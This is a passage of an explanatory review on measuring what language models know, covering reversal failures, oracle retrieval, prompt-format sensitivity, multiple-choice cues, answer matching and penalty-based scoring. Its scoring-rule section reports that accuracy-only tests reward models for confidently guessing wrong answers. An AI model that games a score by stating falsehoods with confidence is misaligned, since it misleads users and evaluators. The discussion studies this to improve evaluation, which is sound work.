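Lampinen and colleagues compared these models with a system that received the relevant training document, or the record of a relevant maze run, in its prompt. They call this "oracle retrieval" because they guarantee that the prompt includes the right episode. The prompt usually also contained unrelated episodes, for a total of three to seven. The system received episodes this way during training too, but the researchers did not train it to predict the text of the added documents.

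With the right episode in the prompt, Lampinen and colleagues' system did very well on the missing reversals and the unused code symbols. It did better than the ordinary agents in the mazes but was far from perfect. The benefit was smaller on the category questions.

Success with the episode in the prompt shows that the model can interpret the question, carry out the task and give the answer in an acceptable form. If it fails without the episode, the cause must be in storage or retrieval. The forward question helps to separate those two. A model that correctly answers whom Plato taught has stored the connection, so its failure on the reversed question is a retrieval failure. *AusClinBench* compared results with and without the rule in the prompt, but did not separately check whether the model had stored the rule.

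When the model in the first benchmark fails to answer a reversed question, an evaluator could still find the answer by asking the forward question about each of the 1,000 entities and looking for "fep" among the answers. The weights contain enough information for this search, but the model does not perform it when asked the reversed question.

Success with the episode is less impressive when the model can get the answer by copying. "Plato taught Aristotle" contains two names, and the question already uses one of them, so the model can just copy the other. Berglund and colleagues' prompt test has this weakness. All four sizes of GPT-3 scored between 96.67% and 100% when they had to reverse a fact in the prompt, but they had seen three worked examples, and each question concerned a single fact. The codebook test is harder to pass by copying, because the model has to look up each symbol separately.

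A model also has to learn how to use an episode in its prompt. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the training examples that showed both directions of a fact together, the system given the right document scored only about 12% on the missing reversals. Without similar training examples for the codebooks, it scored about 6%. The prompt always contained the information, so its absence cannot explain these failures.

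Two further checks support the idea that the episode's content mattered. Adding irrelevant documents did not help, and neither did giving the ordinary model much larger batches of training text. But the researchers chose the episode themselves, and in the text mazes they had to choose past routes that started at or near the agent's current position. A working system would have to find the right episode on its own, which is the hardest practical problem.

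### Do the remedies reveal hidden learning?

Researchers have found several ways to prevent reversal failures. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on ordinary text and on a reversed copy that kept names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved reversal scores with the same amount of computing. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in text. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%.

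Both remedies give the model practice predicting the name from the description, so the reversed fact is no longer latent. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this interpretation on four reversal benchmarks. Models succeeded only when training had explicitly required them to predict the entity that answers the reversed question. Internal measurements also suggested that the models had stored the two directions as separate entries. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on both orders made accuracy in the two directions nearly identical, and attributed the failures to word order rather than difficulty with inverse relations.

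Training on some facts can still help a model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li found that training on varied biographies of some people, whom they called celebrities, also improved answers about people with only one biography. Reversal has not transferred in this way. Lampinen and colleagues' models learned 19,800 reversed facts but still failed on the remaining 200. Training on a few well-covered subjects may therefore teach a model to connect facts with names without teaching it to use those connections in reverse.

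Some reversed questions are unfair because the original statement doesn't imply its reverse. For example, "A cat is an animal" doesn't imply that an animal is a cat. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that a test which only swaps the two terms may reward a model for a mistaken inference. Berglund and colleagues guarded against this by writing descriptions that each applied to only one person.

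### Exploration without a reward

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, claim that language models show latent learning. They studied post-training, where a developer can leave out the reward, using Qwen and Llama models that had already been trained to follow instructions.

In the first stage, a model wrote four answers to each mathematics question, and the researchers trained it on all four without marking them. In the second stage, they rewarded it for correct answers. They compared the resulting model with the starting model, the model after the first stage alone, and a model rewarded throughout. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests, in percent.

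| Model | Start | Unrewarded only | Rewarded throughout | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

The two-stage models beat those rewarded throughout in every row, but only by 0.4 to 3.1 points. Two of the six tests are so short that one extra correct answer raises the score on that test by 2.5 or 3.3 points. Five extra correct answers on these tests account for 2.5 of the 3.1 points gained by the smallest Qwen model. Xiong and colleagues also report the best average from each run and do not measure how much repeated runs vary. They set both kinds of training to 500 steps but do not say whether the two-stage models had 500 steps in total or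 1,000. Extra training might explain differences this small.

The gains from the unrewarded stage alone are larger, but the largest probably reflects a change in how the model wrote its answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 8B Llama model rose from 23.0% to 64.4%. Before training, it had scored below the 1B model's 26.8%, but a model eight times larger is unlikely to know less school mathematics. More probably, many of its answers were in a form that the scorer could not read.

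One possible cause is the training formula. The algorithm normally gives each answer an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. If all four answers earned the same reward, none would be above average and the rewards would have no effect. Xiong and colleagues instead set every advantage to 1, which makes whatever the model has just written more likely. This resembles feeding a rat after every run, whichever way it went, more than leaving the goal box empty.

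The formula also divides each answer's contribution by its length, |*o*|. Leaving aside a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, the expected direction of the first update is

E[(1/|o|) ∇ log π(o)] = ∇E[1/|o|]

where π(*o*) is the probability that the model writes answer *o*, E is the average over its possible answers, and ∇ is the direction of steepest increase. Following it raises the average of 1/|*o*|, so it favours shorter answers. These are more likely to finish within the limit of 3,072 tokens and give the scorer something to mark. A comparison of answer lengths before and after the unrewarded stage would help to show whether this explains the gains.

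Xiong and colleagues offer a different explanation. They prove that unrewarded training cannot lower expected performance if the current model already gives relatively more probability to better tokens than a reference model does. The training then strengthens this existing tendency, which could improve retrieval or expression without the model storing anything new.

The second set of experiments, on operating computers and phones, gave mixed results. After the unrewarded stage, a 3B Qwen model chose the right type of action on one benchmark 67.3% of the time, up from 38.3%. That was better than the 54.7% it reached with rewards throughout. The 7B model improved only from 55.7% to 57.7%, and did slightly worse than before on another benchmark.

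The two papers use "latent learning" to mean different things. Lampinen and colleagues ask whether a model can use information that its earlier task did not require. Xiong and colleagues ask whether practice improves performance when nobody marks the answers. Their models practised mathematics and were then tested on mathematics, so the tests did not require information stored for a different use. The models also improved before any reward, whereas Blodgett's rats hardly improved until he fed them in the maze. Both sets of results can therefore be correct, but only Lampinen and colleagues test whether a model keeps information that it needs only for a later task.

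A stronger version of Xiong and colleagues' experiment would have some models practise on questions containing invented facts and others on questions without them, then reward all the models for using those facts. If only the models that practised with the facts did well, a general improvement in writing answers could not be the reason.

### What invented facts can settle

Most of the evidence that models fail to use what they have stored comes from experiments with invented facts. With real facts, it is hard to know what the training text contained. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that deleting a test question from web text is not enough, because a paraphrase, a French version or an ungrammatical copy may remain. An experimenter who invents facts and adds them to the training text knows every form in which they appear.

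Invented facts also make it easier to control for guessing. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that Berglund and colleagues paired names and descriptions at random to keep the facts from matching or contradicting anything in pre-training. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses biographies in which no fact follows from any other, so a model has to recall each one rather than infer it.

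The most direct exposure control is to invent twice as many facts as the experiment needs, plant a random half and test the model on both halves. Suppose it answers a share *A* of the planted questions and a share *g* of the unplanted ones. If it guesses equally well in both halves when it can't recall the answer, the accounting formula from the first section gives the share of planted facts that it stored, retrieved and expressed:

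x = (A − g) / (1 − g)

If a model answers 60% of the planted questions and 20% of the unplanted ones, *x* is 50%, so the model must store at least half the planted facts. The true share may be much higher, as it was for the model that memorised the biographies but answered only 9.7% of the questions.

Natural text differs from these experiments in ways that could move the results in either direction. Real facts have associations that random pairing removes. For example, someone born in Lyon probably speaks French, and a model can use such regularities to answer questions it could not answer by recall. Well-known facts also appear in many wordings and in both orders, the variety that raised Allen-Zhu and Li's score to 96.6%. Experiments without that variety may underestimate how well models do on familiar subjects.

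The experiments may overstate how much models retain about obscure subjects. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's models was trained on each biography 540 times, while a web page about a minor official may appear in the training text once. Golovneva and colleagues argue that reversal failures persist even after training on trillions of tokens because so many facts are rare. Berglund and colleagues added their facts by fine-tuning a finished model, which also differs from learning them in pre-training, although they cite work by Grosse and others that found a similar effect of order in pre-trained models. Experimenters could get closer to natural conditions by inserting invented facts into ordinary articles during pre-training and varying how often each fact appears, in how many wordings and in which order.

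## How much of a retrieval score comes from the format of the test?

An evaluator who has planted an invented fact in the training text still has to decide how to ask for it. The evaluator chooses the question's wording and layout, whether to include worked examples in the prompt, and whether the model answers freely or picks from a list of options. To score the answer, the evaluator can check for an exact match with a reference answer, have another language model grade the reply, or ignore the reply and measure the probability that the tested model gives to the right answer. These choices don't change the weights, so they can't change *s*, the share of facts that the model stores. They affect the other terms of the accounting formula: *r* for retrieval, *e* for expression and *g* for credit without the fact.

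| Format choice | Terms it can change | How |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | *r*, *g* | A new cue may lead to the fact or give the answer away |
| Layout and instructions | mainly *e* | The model may reply in a form that the scorer cannot read |
| Worked examples | mainly *e*, sometimes *r* | Examples show what a reply should look like and may help the model find the answer |
| Answer options | *r*, *e*, *g* | The model can recognise the answer, copy its form or guess it |
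| Order of the options | mainly *g* | An unsure model may favour one position |
| Exact match | *e* | The scorer rejects a right answer in other words |
| Grading by a model | *e*, *g* | The grader accepts other wordings but may also accept errors |
| Comparing probabilities | *e*, *g* | The model need not write a reply, but it can still win the comparison by luck |

### Layout, instructions and examples

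Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much a prompt's layout alone could change a score. They varied the capitalization, spacing, separators and option numbering but kept the words the same. They used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five worked examples in each prompt. For each task they tried ten layouts and recorded the gap between the best and worst scores. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for Meta's Llama-2-13B.

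In one task, Llama-2-7B had to say whether a passage about a stereotype concerned gender, profession, race or religion. It scored 82.6% when the words "passage" and "answer" had no colon after them, and 4.3% when they did. Blind guessing among four categories would score about 25%, so with the colons the model was consistently choosing wrong categories. The passage was in the prompt both times, and the higher score shows the model could classify it.

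A layout that suits one model may not suit another. When one layout beat another on Llama-2-7B, it also did so on Llama-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An evaluator therefore can't solve the problem by using one good layout for every model.

For these results, Sclar and colleagues counted an answer as right if the correct label was the most probable of the valid ones. When they used a stricter rule that required the reply to begin with the correct label, the median gap rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Under some layouts the models often wrote no valid label, which is a failure of expression.

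Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured this kind of failure directly. He asked the same questions from seven tests with five different sets of formatting instructions, and counted the right answers and the replies the scorer could read. The average score differed between the best and worst instructions by 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and by 76.3 points for Microsoft's Phi-4. One set of instructions asked for the answer in JSON, a structured data format, with no other markup. Phi-4 began 85.3% of its replies to these instructions with code-block markers. The scorer could read only 2.8% of all its replies to them, and Phi-4's accuracy was 0.7%.

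That score would matter to a company whose software has to read the JSON, but it isn't evidence of what Phi-4 knows. Mehta also cut every reply off after 24 tokens, even though one set of instructions asked the model to write out its reasoning first. A longer limit might have narrowed some of the gaps. He recommends publishing the share of readable replies beside the accuracy, which would at least let readers see when a low score is mostly a formatting problem.

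Worked examples can fix such problems by showing the model what a reply should look like, as they did for the medically trained Llama model in the first section. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) describes earlier work in which examples helped even when their content was irrelevant to the question. This suggests that much of their benefit comes from helping the model express its answer. The order of the examples can also change the score, although models given hundreds of examples are less sensitive to it.

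### How much comes from rigid scoring?

By 2024 several studies had reported that a prompt's wording could change a model's score substantially. In one, reviewed in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues suspected that the scoring methods were causing much of this variation. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates, which differed in their instructions, option labels and requested reply format. They scored the replies with the usual automatic rules, and then with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. Gemini was given the question, the reference answer and the reply, and judged whether the reply meant the same thing as the reference answer.

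On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's automatic scores ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The model rankings also varied less across templates. The table gives the average correlation between the rankings that two templates produce, where 1 means the same order. The first three rows cover four open models, and the last covers all seven.

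| Test | Automatic rules | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The judge made no difference on MATH because its automatic scorer already recognised equivalent expressions. So rigid scoring rules cause the problem, and a well-written program can score answers as well as a judge.

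On the three science tests, the automatic rule compared the probabilities of the answer options without having the model generate a reply. But some templates asked for a sentence such as "I have chosen option B". If a model is about to write "I", its probabilities for the letters at that point may not be useful. This probably explains why Gemma-2's lowest score was 25%, the same as random guessing.

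Hua and colleagues also tested an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat from 2023, because newer models might be less sensitive to wording. Using the judge instead of rigid scoring reduced the standard deviation of its scores across wordings from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised its average score from 37% to 56%, so rigid scoring had exaggerated the older model's sensitivity as well.

The average score can stay steady across templates while individual answers change. Three students graded replies to 50 questions from each of six tests, with all 12 templates. Their verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, so the judge was not missing differences that people could see. Whether the answer was right depended on the template for 27% of the questions overall and 48% of those from GPQA Diamond.

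Only one of the six tests, SimpleQA, consists of closed-book factual questions, and 88% of its questions got the same verdict under every template. But the templates only added an opening sentence, such as one telling the model to channel its inner detective. The question itself stayed the same, so they did not test whether a different cue would help the model recall the fact. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* reworded the questions and found facts that a model typically gave in response to only about one wording in six.

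### Why the studies disagree

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) found very large effects even though they used a model to judge the answers. They rewrote each of 1,500 problems in about 20 ways, for example by making it more polite, adding a persona or turning it into a series of questions. Phi-4 answered 93.4% of the school mathematics problems correctly in their original wording. It answered 38.2% of them correctly in every version and 99.2% correctly in at least one.

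In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects when they paraphrased questions from six multiple-choice tests. The worst type of paraphrase lowered the average score by 0.4 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, by at most 1.2 for six open models, and by 5.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5 with thinking set to the minimum. Typing errors, missing words and odd spacing lowered scores more, by 6.5 to 9.4 points across all eight models. These changes may well affect retrieval, since a misspelt name is a poorer cue.

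All three studies included Llama 3.1 8B, so its results show how much depends on the change and the measure.

| Study | What changed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Instructions and option labels | Standard deviation of the average score, ARC-Challenge | 1.0 point |
| Romanou and colleagues | Paraphrased questions | Fall in average score with the worst paraphrase type | 0.0 points |
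| Romanou and colleagues | Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | Fall in average score with the worst padding type | 21.6 points |
| Thakur and colleagues | Rewritten questions | Fall in score if every version must be right, MMLU | 45.8 points |

The last measure is much stricter than the others. Suppose each rewrite has an independent 5% chance of turning a right answer into a wrong one. The average score on any one rewrite would fall by about a twentieth, or less if some wrong answers became right. But only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the right answers would stay right through all 20 rewrites. Phi-4 kept 41% of its right answers on the school mathematics problems. Rewriting affects some problems more than others, so the real chance per rewrite was probably above 5% on average. Even so, a modest effect per rewrite can produce a very large gap over 20 rewrites.

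Counting a problem as solved if the model succeeds on any version has the opposite fault, because it gives credit for lucky guesses. Thakur and colleagues describe a success after rewording as a hidden capability. Mistral-7B's score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, rose from 54.8% to 92.4% when counted this way. A model that guessed independently at random on each of 20 versions would get 99.7% of questions right at least once.

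The studies also differed in how much they changed. Hua and colleagues left the question itself intact on most of their tests, while Thakur and colleagues rewrote whole problems, many of which required several steps of calculation. Heavy rewriting can damage a problem. In one example from Thakur and colleagues, the rewrite turned a problem about adding up the thicknesses of four books into a string of questions, and Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. The paper prints only part of that rewrite, which contains no measurements, so Phi-4 was right if the rest had none either. Another language model checked that each rewrite kept the original answer, but the researchers did not compare the pipeline's judgments with human ones.

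So the average scores of recent models are fairly steady under ordinary paraphrasing when the scorer is tolerant, and much less steady under typing errors, padding or a rigid scorer. Steady averages are enough for many comparisons between models, although small changes can still reorder models with similar scores. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change altered the order of their six open models in 63% of cases. Testing whether a model stores a particular fact requires several wordings, because a steady average is weak evidence about any single answer.

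### Passing multiple choice without the fact

A model that can't recall the answer may still choose the right option on a multiple-choice test. It may have stored enough information to rule out two of the four options, which raises its chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%. The options may also contain cues, such as a right answer that is longer or more carefully qualified than the others, or is the odd one out.

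Researchers can look for cues in the answer options by hiding the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right option from the options alone, then tested it on questions left out of the fine-tuning.

| Test | Blind guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
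| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra wrong ones. The extra options made blind guessing less successful but did not lower the options-only score. Wrong options written by a language model may have a recognisable style. GoldenSwag was selected from an older test to reduce such faults, but its options revealed more about the answer than those of the older test, on which the fine-tuned model scored 87%.

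These cues can greatly change what a score means. Suppose a model scores 70% on MMLU-Pro. If *g* is 0.10, the accounting formula implies the model retrieved and expressed the answers to 67% of the questions. If *g* is 0.41, the figure is 49%. The second calculation assumes the model exploits the cues as well as the fine-tuned model does, and that the cues work equally well on the questions it cannot answer.

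An ordinary model hasn't been trained to answer from the options alone. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro this way before fine-tuning and 61% after. Even a model that can use the cues may not do so when it also sees the question. Success on the options alone can also come from knowledge. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so a model that sees one true statement and one false one may know which is true. The fairest estimate of *g* therefore comes from giving the tested model itself the options without the question, then examining how it could have chosen.

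The order of the options matters most when a model is unsure. A model that picks the first option whenever it doesn't know gets those questions right only when the answer comes first. If the answers are spread evenly over four positions, it averages 25% on those questions, as random guessing would, so the overall score doesn't reveal the habit. Romanou and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which reordering the options changed scores. An evaluator can detect the habit by asking each question four times, with the answer in a different position each time, and giving credit only if the model is right every time. A model that always picks the first option then gets no credit, and one that guesses independently each time gets credit for only 0.4% of questions.

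### Free answers and a reference

Removing the answer options removes their cues, but someone then has to grade free text. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a second model is given the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decides whether the two answers are equivalent. Hua's team used a judge in essentially this way. Matching a reply to a reference answer is easier than deciding whether the reply is correct without one.

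The table compares several methods on the hardest MATH problems, where a program can reliably check whether a free-form answer is right. It shows how well each method's verdicts on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the program's. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Compare the probabilities of the options, without showing them | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
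| Show each option separately and ask whether it is correct | 0.43 |
| Large model judges the reply without a reference | 0.72 |
| Small model matches the reply to a reference | 0.97 |

In ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the errors gave the model credit for problems it could not solve in free form. Showing each option separately produced an overall score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its agreement was still only 0.43 because it often credited the wrong problems. A method whose average looks right may therefore be unreliable for identifying which facts a model can recall.

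The researchers hand-graded four leading models' replies to questions with answers in ordinary language. Recent matching models agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Across the models the researchers tested on GPQA Diamond, free-answer scores were more than 20 points below multiple-choice scores.

Some of that 20-point fall comes from losing guesses and cues, which lowers *g*, and some probably comes from weakly stored facts that the models can recognise but not recall. The fall therefore doesn't mean that the models had stored 20 points' worth fewer facts than people thought. The options also act as feedback. The researchers noticed that models often work out an answer, find that it isn't among the options, and try again.

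Answer matching also has limits. Many multiple-choice questions are too vague without their options, so the researchers had to discard more than half of the questions in the two tests. The remaining questions were skewed towards science and mathematics. The researchers also did not test whether a model could get credit by listing several possible answers, which would raise *g* again.

### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

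An evaluator can also test a model without asking for a reply, by giving it the text "The band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club was" and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "Oasis" and "Blur" as the next words. The model doesn't have to follow instructions or produce an answer in the right form, so most problems of expression disappear.

Hu and Levy (2023) showed that a model's reply to a question about language can differ from what its probabilities imply, so the two measures are not interchangeable. Ying, Collins and colleagues note this finding in their 2025 review, *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. Hu and Frank (2024) added that the extra demands of a task can hide an ability, especially in smaller models. A small model may store a fact but still fail the test because it can't also handle a complicated instruction.

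Animal researchers also have to separate ability from the effects of test format. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, by Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, describes dogs that seemed unable to keep track of a hidden reward when an experimenter moved it in a container. The dogs were following the container instead, and other tests suggested that they could track hidden objects. For language models, the paper gives the example of arithmetic. Models split long numbers into tokens in awkward places, and splitting the digits from right to left can greatly improve their accuracy.

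Later results partly support the idea that smaller models' scores drop more. In the *Brittlebench* tests, padding the prompt with stray characters lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points and Qwen3-8B's by 16.5, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each lost less than 2. However, typing errors and similar changes lowered the scores of large and small models by about the same amount, and a 4B Qwen model lost less from padding than the 8B one. Size doesn't fully explain Mehta's results either. His formatting instructions changed Gemma-2-9B's score by 55 points and the smaller Mistral-7B's by 22.

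Reading probabilities can also mislead. In the table above, this method agreed with the correct verdicts hardly better than chance, probably because a model usually has to work through a competition problem before the right answer becomes probable. Recalling the name of a band takes less working out, but the evaluator still has to read the probabilities at a point where the answer would naturally come next. The templates asking for "I have chosen option B" did not allow this. Long answers also tend to get lower probabilities than short ones, because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one.

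A famous name can also be more probable than an obscure one regardless of the question. "Oasis" might beat the name of a little-known band after almost any sentence about a Manchester club. Berglund and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing the correct name with another from the same fine-tuning data. An evaluator working with real facts can check for it by replacing the Boardwalk with a club where Oasis did not start out. If "Oasis" is just as probable after the new sentence, its original probability is not evidence that the model had connected the band with the Boardwalk.

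## How do scoring rules change what a model appears to know?

After sorting responses into right answers, wrong answers and refusals, an evaluator must decide how many points each is worth. Most tests of language models use plain accuracy, which gives a refusal no more points than an error, so guessing raises the model's expected score however small its probability *p* of being right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence, because developers tune models to do well on tests that don't reward "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used tests the researchers examined gave no credit for that reply. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale, and its grading instructions may give "I don't know" fewer points than a helpful reply with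 factual errors.

Suppose two models take the same test of 100 questions. Model X knows 50 answers and guesses the other 50, getting 10 of them right, so it finishes with 60 right and 40 wrong. Model Y knows 55 answers and declines to answer the other 45. X scores higher on plain accuracy, 60% to 55%, although Y knows more. In the accounting formula from the first section, X has *x* = 0.50 and *g* = 0.2, while Y has *x* = 0.55 and *g* = 0. If the test deducts a point for each error, X drops to 20 points and Y stays at 55. Any deduction larger than an eighth of a point per error puts Y ahead.

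### Setting the price of an error

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t*, stating it in the prompt, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. "I don't know" scores zero. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the deduction is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, and the expected score simplifies to 4*p* − 3. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. (The 2025 paper prints a deduction of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) A threshold of 0.5 means a deduction of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 means a deduction of 9. At *t* = 0 the rule is plain accuracy.

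*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale. The paper notes that the rule gives a model a reason to decline when it is likely to be wrong but doesn't help the model recognize those cases, which is the rule's main limitation.

Exams for people have long deducted points for errors, and candidates usually know the rule in advance, but language models are usually not told how they will be scored. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. In February 2026 they asked four leading models the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA, with and without stating the scoring rule. Haas's team built *SimpleQA Verified* from the same set. The figures below for wrong and declined answers are calculated from the published scores, so rounding may have shifted them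 by a point.

| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no rule stated | 71% | 49% | 49% | 37% |
| Wrong, no rule stated | 28% | 44% | 47% | 30% |
| Declined, no rule stated | 1% | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Right, told never to decline | 71% | 50% | 49% | 46% |
| Right minus wrong, no rule stated | 43 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Right minus wrong, one-point penalty stated | 46 | 18 | 22 | 14 |

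On plain accuracy, GPT-5 beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 12 points. The lead shrank to 4 points when the prompt told both models never to decline, so most of the original gap came from Claude declining more often. Claude moved slightly ahead when the evaluator deducted a point per error without telling the models, but GPT-5 led again when the prompt stated the deduction. The ranking changed even though the models' weights stayed the same. The researchers used default settings and did not equalise cost, so the table is better evidence about scoring rules than about which model has the most knowledge.

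The researchers' main reason for stating the penalty is that an unstated one favours whichever model happens to be about as cautious as the penalty requires. They concede that people rarely give a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use.

The same paper helps estimate how many of the questions GPT-5 mini declined it could have answered, an issue raised in the first section. With no rule stated, GPT-5 mini got 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. When the prompt told it never to decline, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. If its other answers didn't change, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to attempt. Some of that 9% must be luck. So GPT-5 mini would have got a few of the declined questions right, but most of them wrong.

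Scoring models by accuracy can also discourage developers from reducing errors. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% but also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

### How factuality tests count refusals

Haas and colleagues use an F-score on *SimpleQA Verified*, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy on the questions attempted. If a model attempts *a* of *n* questions and gets *k* right, then

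F = 2k / (n + a)

Attempting another question raises a model's F-score (*F*) whenever the chance of a right answer exceeds *F*/2. A model with an F-score of 60% therefore improves its score by guessing when it is more than 30% confident. This threshold is never above 50%, so the F-score discourages wild guesses but still rewards many answers that are probably wrong.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test from the company Artificial Analysis, penalises errors more heavily. Its index is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, and refusals count as zero. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with *t* = 0.5. The test also has a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among questions the model did not get right. Models X and Y scored as follows.

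| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 60% | 100% |
| F-score | 60% | 71% |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | 55 |
| Right minus three times wrong | −60 | 55 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 0% |

The hallucination rate on *AA-Omniscience* is easy to misread because it covers only the questions that a model did not get right. A model that got 99 questions out of 100 right and guessed wrongly on the last would have a hallucination rate of 100%. Live in the Future, a blog, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, and concludes that the model produces about 1.5 wrong answers for each right one. But the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right. If the blog's two figures are correct, the model gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions, or about 0.65 for each right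 one, and its index would be about 20.

### Saying yes too easily

Caution also affects tests that don't allow refusals. In a yes-or-no recognition test, a person studies a list of words and then says whether each word in a second list was in the first. Someone who says yes every time is right about all the studied words and wrong about all the new ones.

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell old items from new ones from how willing they are to say yes. *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* describes the usual version. Each item produces a feeling of familiarity, which is stronger on average for old items, and the person says yes when it exceeds a certain level, called the criterion. Let *H* be the hit rate, the share of old items that get a yes, and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of new items that get a yes. (This *F* is unrelated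 to the F-score.) The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.841) is 1. Sensitivity and willingness to say yes are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means a greater willingness to say yes. Two people with equally good memories can get quite different results:

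| | H | F | d′ | c | Correct if half the items are old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.0 | 0 | 84% |
| Person 2 | 0.933 | 0.309 | 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0 | −0.5 | 81% |

On a test that included only old items, Person 2 would appear to have the better memory. The same error can occur when an evaluator shows a language model only true statements and counts how many it endorses. Adding false statements lets the evaluator measure the false-alarm rate. The formulas assume that familiarity follows two bell curves of equal width. If that assumption is wrong, *d′* can shift with the criterion.

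Penalties change where the criterion should be. Suppose a yes earns 1 point for an old item and loses 3 for a new one, while a no scores zero. Saying yes then raises the expected score only when the item is more than 75% likely to be old, the same threshold as before. For *d′* = 2 and equal numbers of old and new items, the best *c* is (ln 3)/2, or about 0.55, which lowers the hit rate to 67% and the false-alarm rate to 6%. Over 100 old and 100 new items, that criterion earns about 49 points, while Person 1 earns 36 and Person 2 earns less than 1, and these scores differ only because of willingness to say yes.

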